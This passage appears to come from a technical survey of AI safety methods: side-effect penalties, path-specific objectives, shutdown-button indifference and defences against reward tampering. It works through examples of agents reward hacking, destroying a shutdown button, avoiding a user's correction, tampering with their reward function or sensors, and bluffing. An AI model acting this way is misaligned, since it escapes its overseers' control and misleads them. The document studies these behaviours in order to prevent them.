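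Turner and colleagues avoid offsetting by asking what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalised only once for saving the vase, when it earns the reward. This "stepwise" baseline misses delayed harm, such as when the agent drops a vase from a tower and it breaks only later. To catch this, the method simulates what would follow with and without the action if the agent then did nothing, and compares the results. With this addition, their agent passed all five of their tests, including the vase and the off-switch. The version of relative reachability they tested failed those two.

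The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives a case where the stepwise baseline fails. An agent has to go to the shop, and if it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. Once it is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing, so the penalty gives it no further reason to close the door. It would have a reason if the penalty instead compared the outcome with a world where the agent never left the house.

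Closing the door is also a kind of offsetting, since the agent undoes an effect of its own action. Whether we want that depends on whether the effect was part of the task. The penalty can't distinguish the two cases, so the 2020 paper relies on the task reward to do so. If the agent earns reward for every moment the vase is safe, and not just for lifting it, it no longer has a reason to put the vase back. So even with a general penalty, the task reward must be written carefully.

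Doing nothing can also be a bad default. If a self-driving car does nothing on a winding road, it crashes. The crash would spill its passenger's coffee, so the car gets no penalty for spilling it while driving. Path-specific objectives also need a default action, so they have a similar problem.

The experiments on these methods are small. In the 2020 paper, an agent without any penalty caused one to three side effects per run in four of the gridworlds. The exact future-task method caused none in three of these, but it ran out of memory in the fourth, a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A neural-network approximation ran on that puzzle but still caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for the unpenalised agent.

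### A broken vase and a changed mind

A robot gets more reward the sooner it crosses a room. A light vase stands on the shortest route and would break without slowing the robot down. The room has 20 possible states, ten with the vase whole and ten with it broken, and the robot can move around freely. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all 20 states, since it can always break the vase later, but once the vase is broken it can reach only ten. With $\gamma = 1$ and the stepwise baseline, the relative reachability penalty for breaking the vase is $\beta \times 10/20 = 0.5\beta$. If walking around the vase reduces the reward by 0.1, any $\beta$ above 0.2 makes the robot walk around it.

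A path-specific objective has no effect here, even if the designer marks the vase as delicate, and the robot still breaks it. The vase doesn't affect the robot's arrival time, so there is no path through it to the reward for the objective to cut. The objective would have an effect if the vase blocked the way, because breaking it would then help the robot arrive sooner.

Suppose a user changes her mind about a new tax after reading an accurate article. She would click on the article with probability 0.6 and on a celebrity story with probability 0.5, and her new opinion doesn't affect her later clicks. If the penalty for a change of opinion this large, measured against a feed without the article, is 0.2, the article scores 0.4 and the recommender shows her the celebrity story. Under a path-specific objective, the article scores 0.6 and the recommender shows it.

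A different baseline could change the penalty's effect. If the user would have learned the same facts from her default feed, the recommender would be penalised for withholding them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) takes advantage of this choice of baseline. It defines a set of "safe shifts" and penalises only departures from them. The designer then has to decide which shifts are safe, which brings back part of the problem of ranking opinions.

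A penalty gives the recommender a reason to keep users' opinions near their baseline, so Ward and colleagues warn that the recommender may try to prevent users from developing new interests. They summarise the difference as "impact measures try not to influence, while path-specific objectives don't try to influence".

The path-specific objective gives no weight to bad changes of mind either. If a false article about the tax would get 0.7 clicks, the recommender shows it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that such objectives do nothing about echo chambers, and that adding a penalty would bring back some of the bad incentives.

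The general penalties are also limited when people are involved. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the future-task method and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options. They protect a vase because the agent might need it later, but they penalise a change in a user's opinion only if it affects what the agent can do. A penalty on opinion change therefore needs its own measure of opinion.

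### What each method needs to know

| | Value in the reward | Penalty on change | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer supplies | A ranking of outcomes for everything that matters | A baseline, a measure of change and a weight | A causal diagram, a list of delicate variables and a default action |
| The method estimates | What state the world is in | What would have happened under the baseline | The delicate variables under the default action, and the reward the agent's action would then have earned |
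| Vase on the shortest route | Safe if the designer thought of vases | Safe if the weight is large enough | Broken |
| Accurate news | Depends on how the designer ranks opinions | The recommender may hide it | The recommender shows it if it draws enough clicks without changing her mind |

The great advantage of a side-effect penalty is that the designer doesn't have to specify each thing the agent should leave alone, such as a vase. A path-specific objective requires her to draw the relevant variables, decide which are delicate and find a way to observe them. Farquhar and colleagues note that something like a belief is hard to observe.

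Impact penalties and path-specific objectives need much of the same information when applied to a user's opinions. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, draw both with a twin graph like the one in Carey's thesis, where the user sees safe content in one half. An impact penalty compares her preferences in the two halves. A path-specific objective takes her preferences from the safe half and uses them to work out how she would respond to the content the recommender actually showed.

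Chance makes such comparisons harder. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent should not interfere when the person is going to knock the vase over, and should avoid breaking it itself when the person is not. Random events therefore have to turn out the same way in the baseline as in the real world, and they say it is unclear how to arrange that outside a simulation.

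### Tests on language-model agents

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (June 2026), Çağatan and Zhao adapted a set of older safety gridworlds to text. The agent sees one score, while a hidden score measures what the designer wanted. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B without telling the models the goal or the rules.

The test for side effects is a version of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the agent must push a box out of its way and can get it permanently stuck. All four models had lower hidden scores than visible scores, by 6.4 to 9.5 points out of a maximum of about 45. Çağatan and Zhao do not treat this as a large gap. But for three of the models, one batch of runs had a hidden score exactly 10 points below the visible one, with the same spread. This suggests the agent lost the same 10 points in every run of the batch, presumably by getting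 the box stuck. The models had no information that the box mattered, and side-effect penalties are meant for this situation.

Reward hacking was more obvious in a boat race that gives points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over a single arrow and scored 12.66 on the hidden measure, while the "Thinking" version of Qwen3 completed laps and scored 48.42. Telling the other version of Qwen3 to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, so unclear instructions explain only part of the failure.

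Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models directly on the visible score. In the boat race, the two largest reached about 22 on the visible score but ended near 0 on the hidden one. They also tried a longer memory of past moves, a bonus for randomness and prompts that encouraged exploration, but none of these fixed the problem in the games where they tried them. They did not train on Sokoban, so the study doesn't show whether training makes side effects worse. They also didn't test side-effect penalties or path-specific objectives. The boat race needs a better reward, and a path constraint would probably not help there, because the unwanted points come from crossing arrows, the route the designer meant to reward.

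More recent models also cause side effects in office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes that the user had authorised. The models made an unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent of runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Rates ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Many of these changes occurred because the models guessed when a request was ambiguous, although they had been instructed to ask. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

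Work on preventing such side effects in language-model agents is less developed. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied them when evaluating these agents. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which cites relative reachability as a precedent, proposes labelling each of an agent's tool actions by how reversible it is. But reversibility alone would not catch every unauthorised change. For example, if two emails have the same subject line, forwarding the wrong one is no harder to undo than forwarding the right one.

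## How is a reward computed along only the permitted paths?

In the cat and panda example, the recommender made one decision, and the designer could hold the user's opinion fixed with simple arithmetic. Most agents act many times, and their actions affect several variables that also affect each other. Researchers have proposed several formulas for excluding a path from the reward in such cases. The formulas differ mainly in where the value of the excluded variable comes from.

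### Ignoring one channel

The forum post *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* describes an idea that Chris Olah had and Jessica Taylor formalised. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Olah co-wrote, calls the same goal "variable indifference" and says it would be useful in many areas of AI safety.

Let $A$ be the agent's action, $B$ the variable whose influence the agent should ignore, and $C$ the outcome, with utility $U(C)$. The agent may choose at random, so a solution is a probability distribution over actions. To score a distribution $d'$ against a distribution $d$, we draw an action $A$ from $d$ and use it only to determine $B$. We then draw an action $A'$ from $d'$ and use it for everything else:

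$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\left[U(C)\right], \quad A \sim d,\; A' \sim d',\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B))$$

The distribution $d$ is a solution if no other distribution $d'$ scores higher against $d$ than $d$ itself does. This is a fixed-point condition, because $d$ appears on both sides of the comparison. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a solution exists.

The post illustrates this with an agent that makes paperclips and has a shutdown button. The agent has four actions, and its utility depends on whether someone presses the button:

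| Action | Real state of the button | Utility if not pressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down | Not pressed | 0 | 10 |
| 2. Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
| 3. Make 10 paperclips | Pressed | 10 | 0 |
| 4. Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Not pressed | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary agent would destroy the button, because its four actions actually earn 0, 5, 0 and 9. Under the new rule, no single action is a solution. If the agent always shuts down, the button stays unpressed, and with an unpressed button it would do better to make 10 paperclips. If it always makes 10 paperclips, someone presses the button, and with a pressed button it would do better to shut down. Always pressing or always destroying the button is not a solution either.

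Now let $p$ be the probability that the button is pressed. With $p$ held fixed, shutting down scores $10p$ and making 10 paperclips scores $10(1-p)$. The agent will mix the two only if they score the same:

$$10p = 10(1-p), \quad \text{so } p = 0.5$$

Of the two actions, making paperclips and shutting down, only the first leads to a press, so the agent must choose it half the time. Both actions then score 5, while destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5, so the agent has no reason to interfere with the button. But its real utility is always 0, because it shuts down when nobody has pressed the button and makes paperclips when somebody will press it.

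Solutions are harder to find when the agent acts repeatedly. The post describes a ten-step game in which a human presses the button once there are eight paperclips. After a press, the agent's utility is the number of steps it spends shut down. The post's proposal is not a solution. It makes seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, which scores 5. Given a 50 per cent chance of a press after step eight, the agent could score 6 by making eight paperclips, looking at the button, and then shutting down if it has been pressed or making more paperclips if not. One solution is to shut down at once with probability 4/9 and otherwise make paperclips until someone presses the button. It scores about 5.6, but its real utility is about 1.1.

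The formula also makes the agent ignore useful evidence. Suppose someone presses a button if a coin lands heads, whatever the agent does. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, and a staple is worth 2 if it is not. An agent that can see the coin should make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, for an average of 2.5. But the formula draws $B$ from a separate run of the world, in which the coin may land differently. The agent therefore ignores the coin and always makes paperclips, for an average of 1.5.

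### Cutting the link to the action

Stuart Armstrong replied with a simpler formula in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*. An ordinary agent estimates how likely each value $b$ is given its action $a$ and its evidence $e$, which is $P(b \mid a, e)$. Armstrong replaced this with $P(b \mid e)$, which treats $B$ as independent of the action:

$$\sum_b P(b \mid e)\; \mathbb{E}\left[U(C) \mid a, b, e\right]$$

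To calculate $P(b \mid e)$, we still have to assume something about how the agent acts. Armstrong's formula therefore needs a second, default distribution over actions, which the agent doesn't optimise. This removes the need to solve for a fixed point. In the paperclip game, if the default is to shut down, the button counts as unpressed and the agent makes 10 paperclips. If the default is to press the button, the agent shuts down.

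Comments on the note point out that an agent with an unrealistic default can be badly wrong about its own situation. For example, if random actions would never lead anyone to press the button, the agent is certain that nobody will press it and doesn't check.

The other problem is that the formula conditions on the button's state instead of setting it from outside. Suppose the agent buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and arranges to press the button unless it wins. An unpressed button then implies a winning ticket. If the default gives a 90 per cent chance that the button stays unpressed, the formula calculates the reward as if the agent had a 90 per cent chance of winning the lottery. Olah and Taylor's formula avoids this by using $do(B)$, which sets the button's state without changing the odds of winning.

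### Path-specific effects

The general method comes from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001). In one of Pearl's examples, a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for them, which may change how well the drug works. To measure the drug's direct effect, we have to fix each patient's aspirin dose. We could give everyone the same dose, which yields what Pearl calls the controlled direct effect, or give each patient the dose she would have taken without the drug, which yields the natural direct effect.

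The natural and controlled direct effects can differ. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when she is on the drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug she would take no aspirin. The controlled direct effect is positive if we fix her aspirin dose at one tablet.

A path-specific objective uses the natural version, because each user keeps the opinion she would have had anyway. If $x$ is the action, $x^*$ the reference action, $Z$ the variable in between and $Y$ the outcome, the natural direct effect is

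$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[Y_{x^*}\right]$$

For a switch from cats to pandas, this is $0.660 - 0.969 = -0.309$ clicks.

Pearl showed that subtracting the effect through opinion from the total effect gives the same result in linear models but not in general. His natural indirect effect keeps the action at its reference value and changes only the variable in between. Here that means showing cats to a user with the opinion that panda posts would have given her. If liking pandas doesn't affect how she responds to cats, the indirect effect is zero. Subtracting it leaves the total gain at 1.031, and the recommender would still show pandas. The change of opinion adds 1.340 clicks only if the recommender also shows pandas.

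Pearl's definition also covers more complicated routes. Each variable keeps its usual function, but the function's inputs can change. If the arrow from a cause to the variable is on a permitted route, the function uses the cause's value in the modified model. Otherwise, it uses the value the cause would have had under the reference action.

For example, let $z = x$, $w = z + x$ and $y = z + 2w$, and let the reference action be $x^* = 0$. With $x = 1$, we get $z = 1$, $w = 2$ and $y = 5$. Suppose we permit only the route $x \to z \to w \to y$. The function for $w$ receives $z = 1$ but $x = 0$, so $w = 1$. The function for $y$ receives $w = 1$ but $z = 0$, so $y = 2$. This route therefore accounts for 2 of the 5 units.

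In this calculation, $z$ equals 1 for one purpose and 0 for another. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) identifies this as the reason one generally can't estimate such effects from data without stronger assumptions. A later section covers this problem.

### From an effect to an objective

Pearl's definition compares two values of a single cause, but an agent usually makes a series of decisions. Farquhar and colleagues deal with this by scoring one action at a time and assuming a policy for the later steps. The procedure is as follows:

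1. Split the state into a delicate part $Z$ and a robust part $S$. In a copy of the causal diagram, cut the arrows into later values of $Z$ from both the agent's actions and $S$. The arrows from $S$ have to go because an action could otherwise reach $Z$ by way of $S$.
2. Assume a policy $\pi$ for the later steps, namely the one the agent currently expects to follow.
3. Choose a default action $\bar a$.
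4. Estimate $Z_{\bar a}$, the values the delicate variables would take at each later step if the agent took the default action now.
5. For each action $a$ the agent could take, simulate what follows. The robust state responds to $a$, while the delicate variables follow $Z_{\bar a}$.
6. Add up the simulated rewards and favour the action with the highest total.

The quantity to maximise is the expected value, over the random noise $\varepsilon$, of

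$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}(\varepsilon)$$

This is the return under action $a$ when $Z$ behaves as it would have under $\bar a$. The path-specific effect also subtracts the return under the default action, but that return is the same for every $a$, so leaving it out doesn't change which action is best.

Both simulations use the same noise, which solves the coin problem. If the coin landed heads in the real world, it also lands heads in the imagined world where the agent took the default action. The button is therefore pressed in both worlds, and the agent can use what it sees.

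Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, applied a version of this procedure to two small games. In one, a player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and either defends or retreats. An opponent, who sees this choice but not the player's strength, wants to attack only if the player is weak. The player gets a reward of 2 for not being attacked and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. If it always defends, the opponent never attacks, and its average reward is 2.9. If it retreats when weak, the opponent attacks when it retreats, and the average falls to 2.8, so bluffing by defending when weak earns slightly more reward. The researchers cut the arrow from the player's move to the opponent's so that bluffing no longer earned anything during training, and the player learned to retreat when weak.

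In the other game, the player can earn reward only by influencing someone else's guess about a hidden number. When the arrow representing that influence is cut, every policy scores the same, so the player learns nothing, not even to report the number honestly. The player did learn honest reporting under a different method, called shielding, which checks each candidate policy for deception and rejects the deceptive ones. Path-specific objectives are therefore a poor fit for tasks such as teaching, where the agent's job is to change the variable that the designer would exclude.

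*MONA* (2025) describes a way to avoid simulating the delicate variables. The agent gets no credit for rewards from later actions, and an overseer's approval of the current action stands in for its long-term consequences. This removes the agent's incentive to control any later state, delicate or not. However, the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action's consequences.

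### Estimating the delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate what the delicate variables would have been. They tried all three in a simulated recommender, with users' preferences as the delicate state:

| Baseline | Value used for the delicate variables | What the designer needs | Version in the simulated recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | What they would become under a trusted default policy | A good simulation of the whole system | The default policy picks topics at random |
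| State | What a rule predicts from the current state | Knowledge of how they normally change | Each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more favoured at each step |
| Fixed value | A recorded value, such as the current or initial one | A record of that value, and little natural change | Preferences stay as they were at the start |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two rougher substitutes. In the recommender, none of the three added more than 15 per cent to the training time.

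With any of these baselines, the imputed value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. Suppose a company estimates a user's "original" opinion from a survey it sends her each Friday. The posts the agent shows her during the week affect her answers, so the agent can raise its reward by changing what she writes. This restores the path through her opinion, by way of the survey. In the extreme case, where the imputed value is the one the agent's actions actually produce, the objective is the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

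The imputed value also shouldn't depend on the policy the agent is learning. If it does, the reward changes whenever the policy changes, and the standard proofs that training converges no longer apply.

### Choosing the default

*Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines harm by comparison with a default action. It treats the default as something the user must specify when asking about harm, and gives no general method for choosing it. Path-specific effects also require the user to specify a default, again with no general method for choosing one.

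A default policy can be bad at the agent's task and still work well as a default. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks. It earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband, and loses 1 for serving someone without one or for asking a guest for identification. A human checks 1 per cent of the guests the robot hasn't checked, and deducts 1 for each mistake. Half of the guests are adults, and the robot can correctly guess from looks whether a guest is an adult two times out of three.

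If the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look like adults, it earns about 0.50 per guest. If it gives them to everyone, it earns 0.99, because it can then sell more drinks. An ordinary reward-maximising robot therefore gives wristbands to children.

Armstrong and O'Rourke change the reward to depend on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had asked everyone for identification. Asking everyone would be expensive, but it would give wristbands to exactly the right people. Under the new reward, extra wristbands no longer bring in more money from drinks, and they increase the risk of a fine, so the robot goes back to giving wristbands only to guests who look like adults.

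This approach doesn't work when people need the excluded variable to control the agent. If the reward depends on whether someone would have pressed a shutdown button under a default policy, really pressing the button doesn't change what the agent is rewarded for. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse a version of the Olah–Taylor idea that avoids this problem. Let $H = 0$ be an instruction to shut down and $H = 1$ an instruction to continue, let $R^N$ be the normal reward, and let $R^S$ be a reward for shutting down. The agent maximises

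$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[R^N \mid do(H=1)\right] + \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[R^S \mid do(H=0)\right]$$

The agent acts both before and after the instruction. Each instruction has a fixed weight in the sum, so the agent can't gain by making one more likely, but it does gain by being ready to follow either. It therefore has a reason not to create helper programs that would keep running after a shutdown. An older method, utility indifference, doesn't provide this reason because it compensates the agent for being shut down, so the agent in effect plans as though no shutdown will happen. Carey and Everitt note that even the newer formula doesn't give the agent a reason to keep the human properly informed.

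### The ice cream and the river

In the ice cream example from Farquhar and colleagues, a person blocks the short path, and the ice cream melts if the agent goes the long way. The person's position is the delicate state, and the agent has three actions:

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Earns 1 and the run ends | Earns 1 and the run ends |
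| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Earns 10 and the run ends |
| Push | The person falls into the river, and the agent earns 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. If the push carried its proper penalty of 11, the same behaviour would earn −1.

Now suppose the designer uses a path-specific objective that fixes the person's position at its current value. When the agent evaluates pushing the person and then taking the short way, the simulated person is still on the path, so the short way earns nothing. The long way earns 1, so the agent takes it. Its return is 1 with or without the penalty.

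However, the agent also earns 1 if it pushes the person and then takes the long way, so it neither gains nor loses by pushing. Even a slight discount on later rewards would make it take the long way immediately. Without a discount, whether the person gets wet depends on how the agent breaks ties.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that takes a random action 10 per cent of the time, as agents often do to explore during training. It sometimes pushes the person by accident. The person's current position is then "in the river", so the simulation shows that the short way is open, and the agent takes it. Its average return rises to 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting the penalty of 11 per push. The difference implies that it pushes the person in about one run in twenty.

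Farquhar and colleagues argue that we often want an agent to behave this way, responding to changes in its environment but not causing them in order to benefit. Once the person is in the river, taking the long way wouldn't help them. An agent that took it anyway would push the person just as often and average only about 0.5 after the penalty.

A designer who dislikes this behaviour could fix the position at its initial value for the whole run. The agent would then treat the short path as blocked even when it was clear. The designer of a recommender faces the same choice when a random experiment makes a user fond of pandas. The recommender will show her more pandas if it uses her current opinion, but if it uses her original one, it will keep choosing posts for tastes she no longer has.

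Leaving the person in the water is harder to defend. Suppose the agent could also pull them out. Doing so would change only the delicate state, so the agent would get no credit for it and wouldn't do it if it took any effort. The designer would have to reward rescues separately.

Accidents also become a problem if a developer compares agents by ordinary return. The clumsy agent averages 1.43 and the careful one averages 1, so the developer would keep the clumsy agent, which knocks people into the river. Comparing them by the path-specific score would avoid this, because both agents score 1.

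## How can an agent be kept from gaining by changing how it is judged?

An agent's reward comes from a physical process. Sensors record what happens, a program turns the record into a number, and people correct the program when it makes mistakes. An agent that can interfere with any part of this process can raise its reward without doing its task, which researchers call reward tampering. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run any code by making the right sequence of moves in the game, so a capable enough agent could use the bug to set its own score.

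A better scoring rule does not prevent tampering, because the agent can tamper with that rule too. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) likewise distinguishes ordinary reward hacking, which calls for a better-specified reward, from tampering, which calls for a design in which the agent does not control its reward signal.

### Two ways to tamper

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, drew causal influence diagrams for two kinds of tampering. To put both in one diagram, let $F_t$ be the reward function in force at step $t$, and let $L_t$ be the way the sensors turn the state $S_t$ into an observation $O_t$. Then $O_t = L_t(S_t)$ and $R_t = F_t(O_t)$, and the agent's first action can reach the next reward by three paths:

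| Path | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| $A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ | Its task |
| $A_1 \to F_2 \to R_2$ | Changes the reward function |
| $A_1 \to L_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ | Changes the information that the function receives |

They illustrate the second path with a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. One setting determines whether each diamond in the goal area counts as +1 or −1, and another does the same for rocks. Both settings start out wrong, so rocks earn reward and diamonds don't. The user corrects them if the agent visits her, but the agent can also flip either setting itself by stepping on a particular tile. An ordinary agent sets both to +1 and then pushes all the diamonds and rocks it can into the goal area.

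In the version for the third path, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can step on another tile to add a fake diamond to its view, as if taping a picture to its camera lens. It earns the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal.

The path through $F_2$ also carries the user's corrections, which the designer wants. The diagram represents corrections and tampering in the same way, so the designer has to say which changes to the function are legitimate.

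### Judging the future by today's function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy for the first kind of tampering in 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. At step $k$, the agent predicts the states its plan would lead to and scores all of them with the reward function it has now. If we leave the sensors aside, it maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} F_k(S_t) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} F_t(S_t)$$

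where $m$ is the last step. A plan that involves rewriting the function no longer scores better for it, because the rewritten function plays no part in the score. The default here is a fixed value, the function as it stands.

This cuts the direct path from $F_2$ to the reward, but a longer one remains. If the user corrects the function at step 2, the agent will start collecting diamonds at step 3, which is a bad outcome by its present function. An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent the correction. In the grid, it walks around the user, leaves the tiles alone and gathers rocks.

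Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a second version of the agent, which plans as though it will always use its current reward function. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or to seek her out. In the grid, the user happens to stand in the agent's path, so she corrects the settings and it gathers diamonds as intended. If she had stood in a corner, it would have kept collecting rocks.

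The result assumes that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the function itself, and that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption fails if people or other programs can read the function. The agent might then rewrite the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

Freezing the reward function doesn't solve the problem of fake diamonds, because the function is working properly on false information. To address this, Everitt and colleagues adopt Bill Hibbard's suggestion to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its own lens knows that the diamond isn't there. Observations still affect its beliefs, so a path from the sensors to the reward remains, but the agent no longer gets any reward for a fake it knows about.

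The agent might now gain by changing the model that produces its beliefs. This can be prevented in the same way, by having the agent plan with its current model and ignore any later change to it. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, which is hard when they are the internal numbers of a neural network. One model might store 90 per cent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first model would then reward the opposite behaviour. The observations must also reveal, at least sometimes, whether the agent has done the task. Everitt and colleagues use the diagrams to argue for these designs and leave testing them to later work.

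### Learning the goal from feedback the agent could not have affected

An agent that ignores future corrections can't prepare for them. A designer may prefer one that treats its goal as provisional and plans to learn more, but such an agent might steer its learning towards goals that are easy to achieve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when such steering is possible.

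In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. Being a banker earns 10 and being a doctor earns 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking the mother subtracts 1 from the total. The child still asks her, for a total of 9 instead of 1, even though asking her earns 1 less than asking the father would for the same career.

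Formally, a learning process $\rho$ gives the probability of each reward function $R$ after a history $h$ of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$ assigns reward functions to possible environments $\mu$ in such a way that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The world determines which reward function is right, and the agent's history is only evidence about which world the agent is in. This holds for the child if the parents always agree, because either parent's answer then reveals the same fact.

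A weaker condition, which Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable, requires only that the agent can't change the average of the reward functions it might learn. From any point onwards, the quantity

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the child's learning is unriggable, since asking either parent gives a 50 per cent chance of each career. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because whenever the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the outcome.

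The weaker condition still allows serious manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it earns the point if its side loses. Either way, there is a 50 per cent chance that the point will depend on white winning, so the process is unriggable. The agent changes the rule anyway, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

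A counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can gain by writing the note itself. This stops working if the agent is told to maximise what someone would have written if nobody had switched it on. It can still forge a note, but the forgery is no evidence of what the note would otherwise have said. This is a policy baseline, as described in the previous section. It cuts the path from the agent's actions through people's feedback to the learned reward function by using the feedback that a fixed default policy would have produced instead.

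Armstrong and colleagues tried this in a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. Under the default policy, the agent walks straight to the mother, so the counterfactual learner always uses the answer she would give.

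| What the parents would say | What the ordinary learner does | Its real score | Counterfactual learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother to hear an answer it could predict, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer an independent coin toss | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

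In the second case, the ordinary learner scores 4.9 by its own measure, which is half the value of the money minus the penalty for one move. It can predict that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, but the prediction doesn't affect its score until it asks, so it doesn't ask. The scores in the third row treat the mother's answer as correct, as the default policy stipulates. The counterfactual learner's lead in that row is partly a result of this choice. If the designer had chosen the father as the default, his answer would have been treated as correct instead.

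Everitt and colleagues discuss a second kind of uninfluenceable learner, which treats the user's real wishes as unknown and her feedback as evidence about them. This agent has no reason to corrupt the evidence, because corrupted feedback would be less informative. It does have a reason to seek more evidence, and could even interrogate her by force to get it. The designer must also specify how feedback relates to wishes, since the agent never observes the wishes and so can't learn the relation from data.

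Both kinds of learner may ignore a genuine correction. The first will ignore it if the user would not have made it under the default policy, and the second will ignore it if its assumptions lead it to treat the correction as uninformative. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to decide a lot in advance.

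### Decoupled approval

The methods above need a model that predicts what would have happened. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates an action from its effect on the feedback without such a model. The agent learns from approval, a person's rating of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. Because the rating already covers those consequences, the agent only has to maximise the next rating.

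An agent that asks for a rating of the action it has just taken can still gain from an action that distorts ratings. A decoupled agent asks about a different action:

1. In state $s$, the agent draws an action $a$ and a query $k$ independently from its policy $\pi_\theta$.
2. It carries out $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$.
3. The person rates $k$, and the agent receives the rating $\tilde d$, which $a$ may have corrupted.
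4. The agent adjusts its parameters to make $k$ more or less likely: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment.

Suppose the agent can work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. An ordinary approval agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent does each half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 to the rating of whichever action it asks about. Working then gets an average rating of 6 and tampering gets 5, so the agent learns to work.

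The proof for this policy-gradient version generalises the example. If corruption adds an amount $c_{s'}$ that does not depend on the query, its expected contribution to the update is

$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\; \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\right] = 0$$

The expectation splits into two factors because $a$ and $k$ are independent, and the second factor is zero because the probabilities of all queries sum to 1. The method cuts the path from an action through the corrupted rating to that action's own reinforcement. Its default is a fresh draw from the agent's current policy, as in Olah and Taylor's formula.

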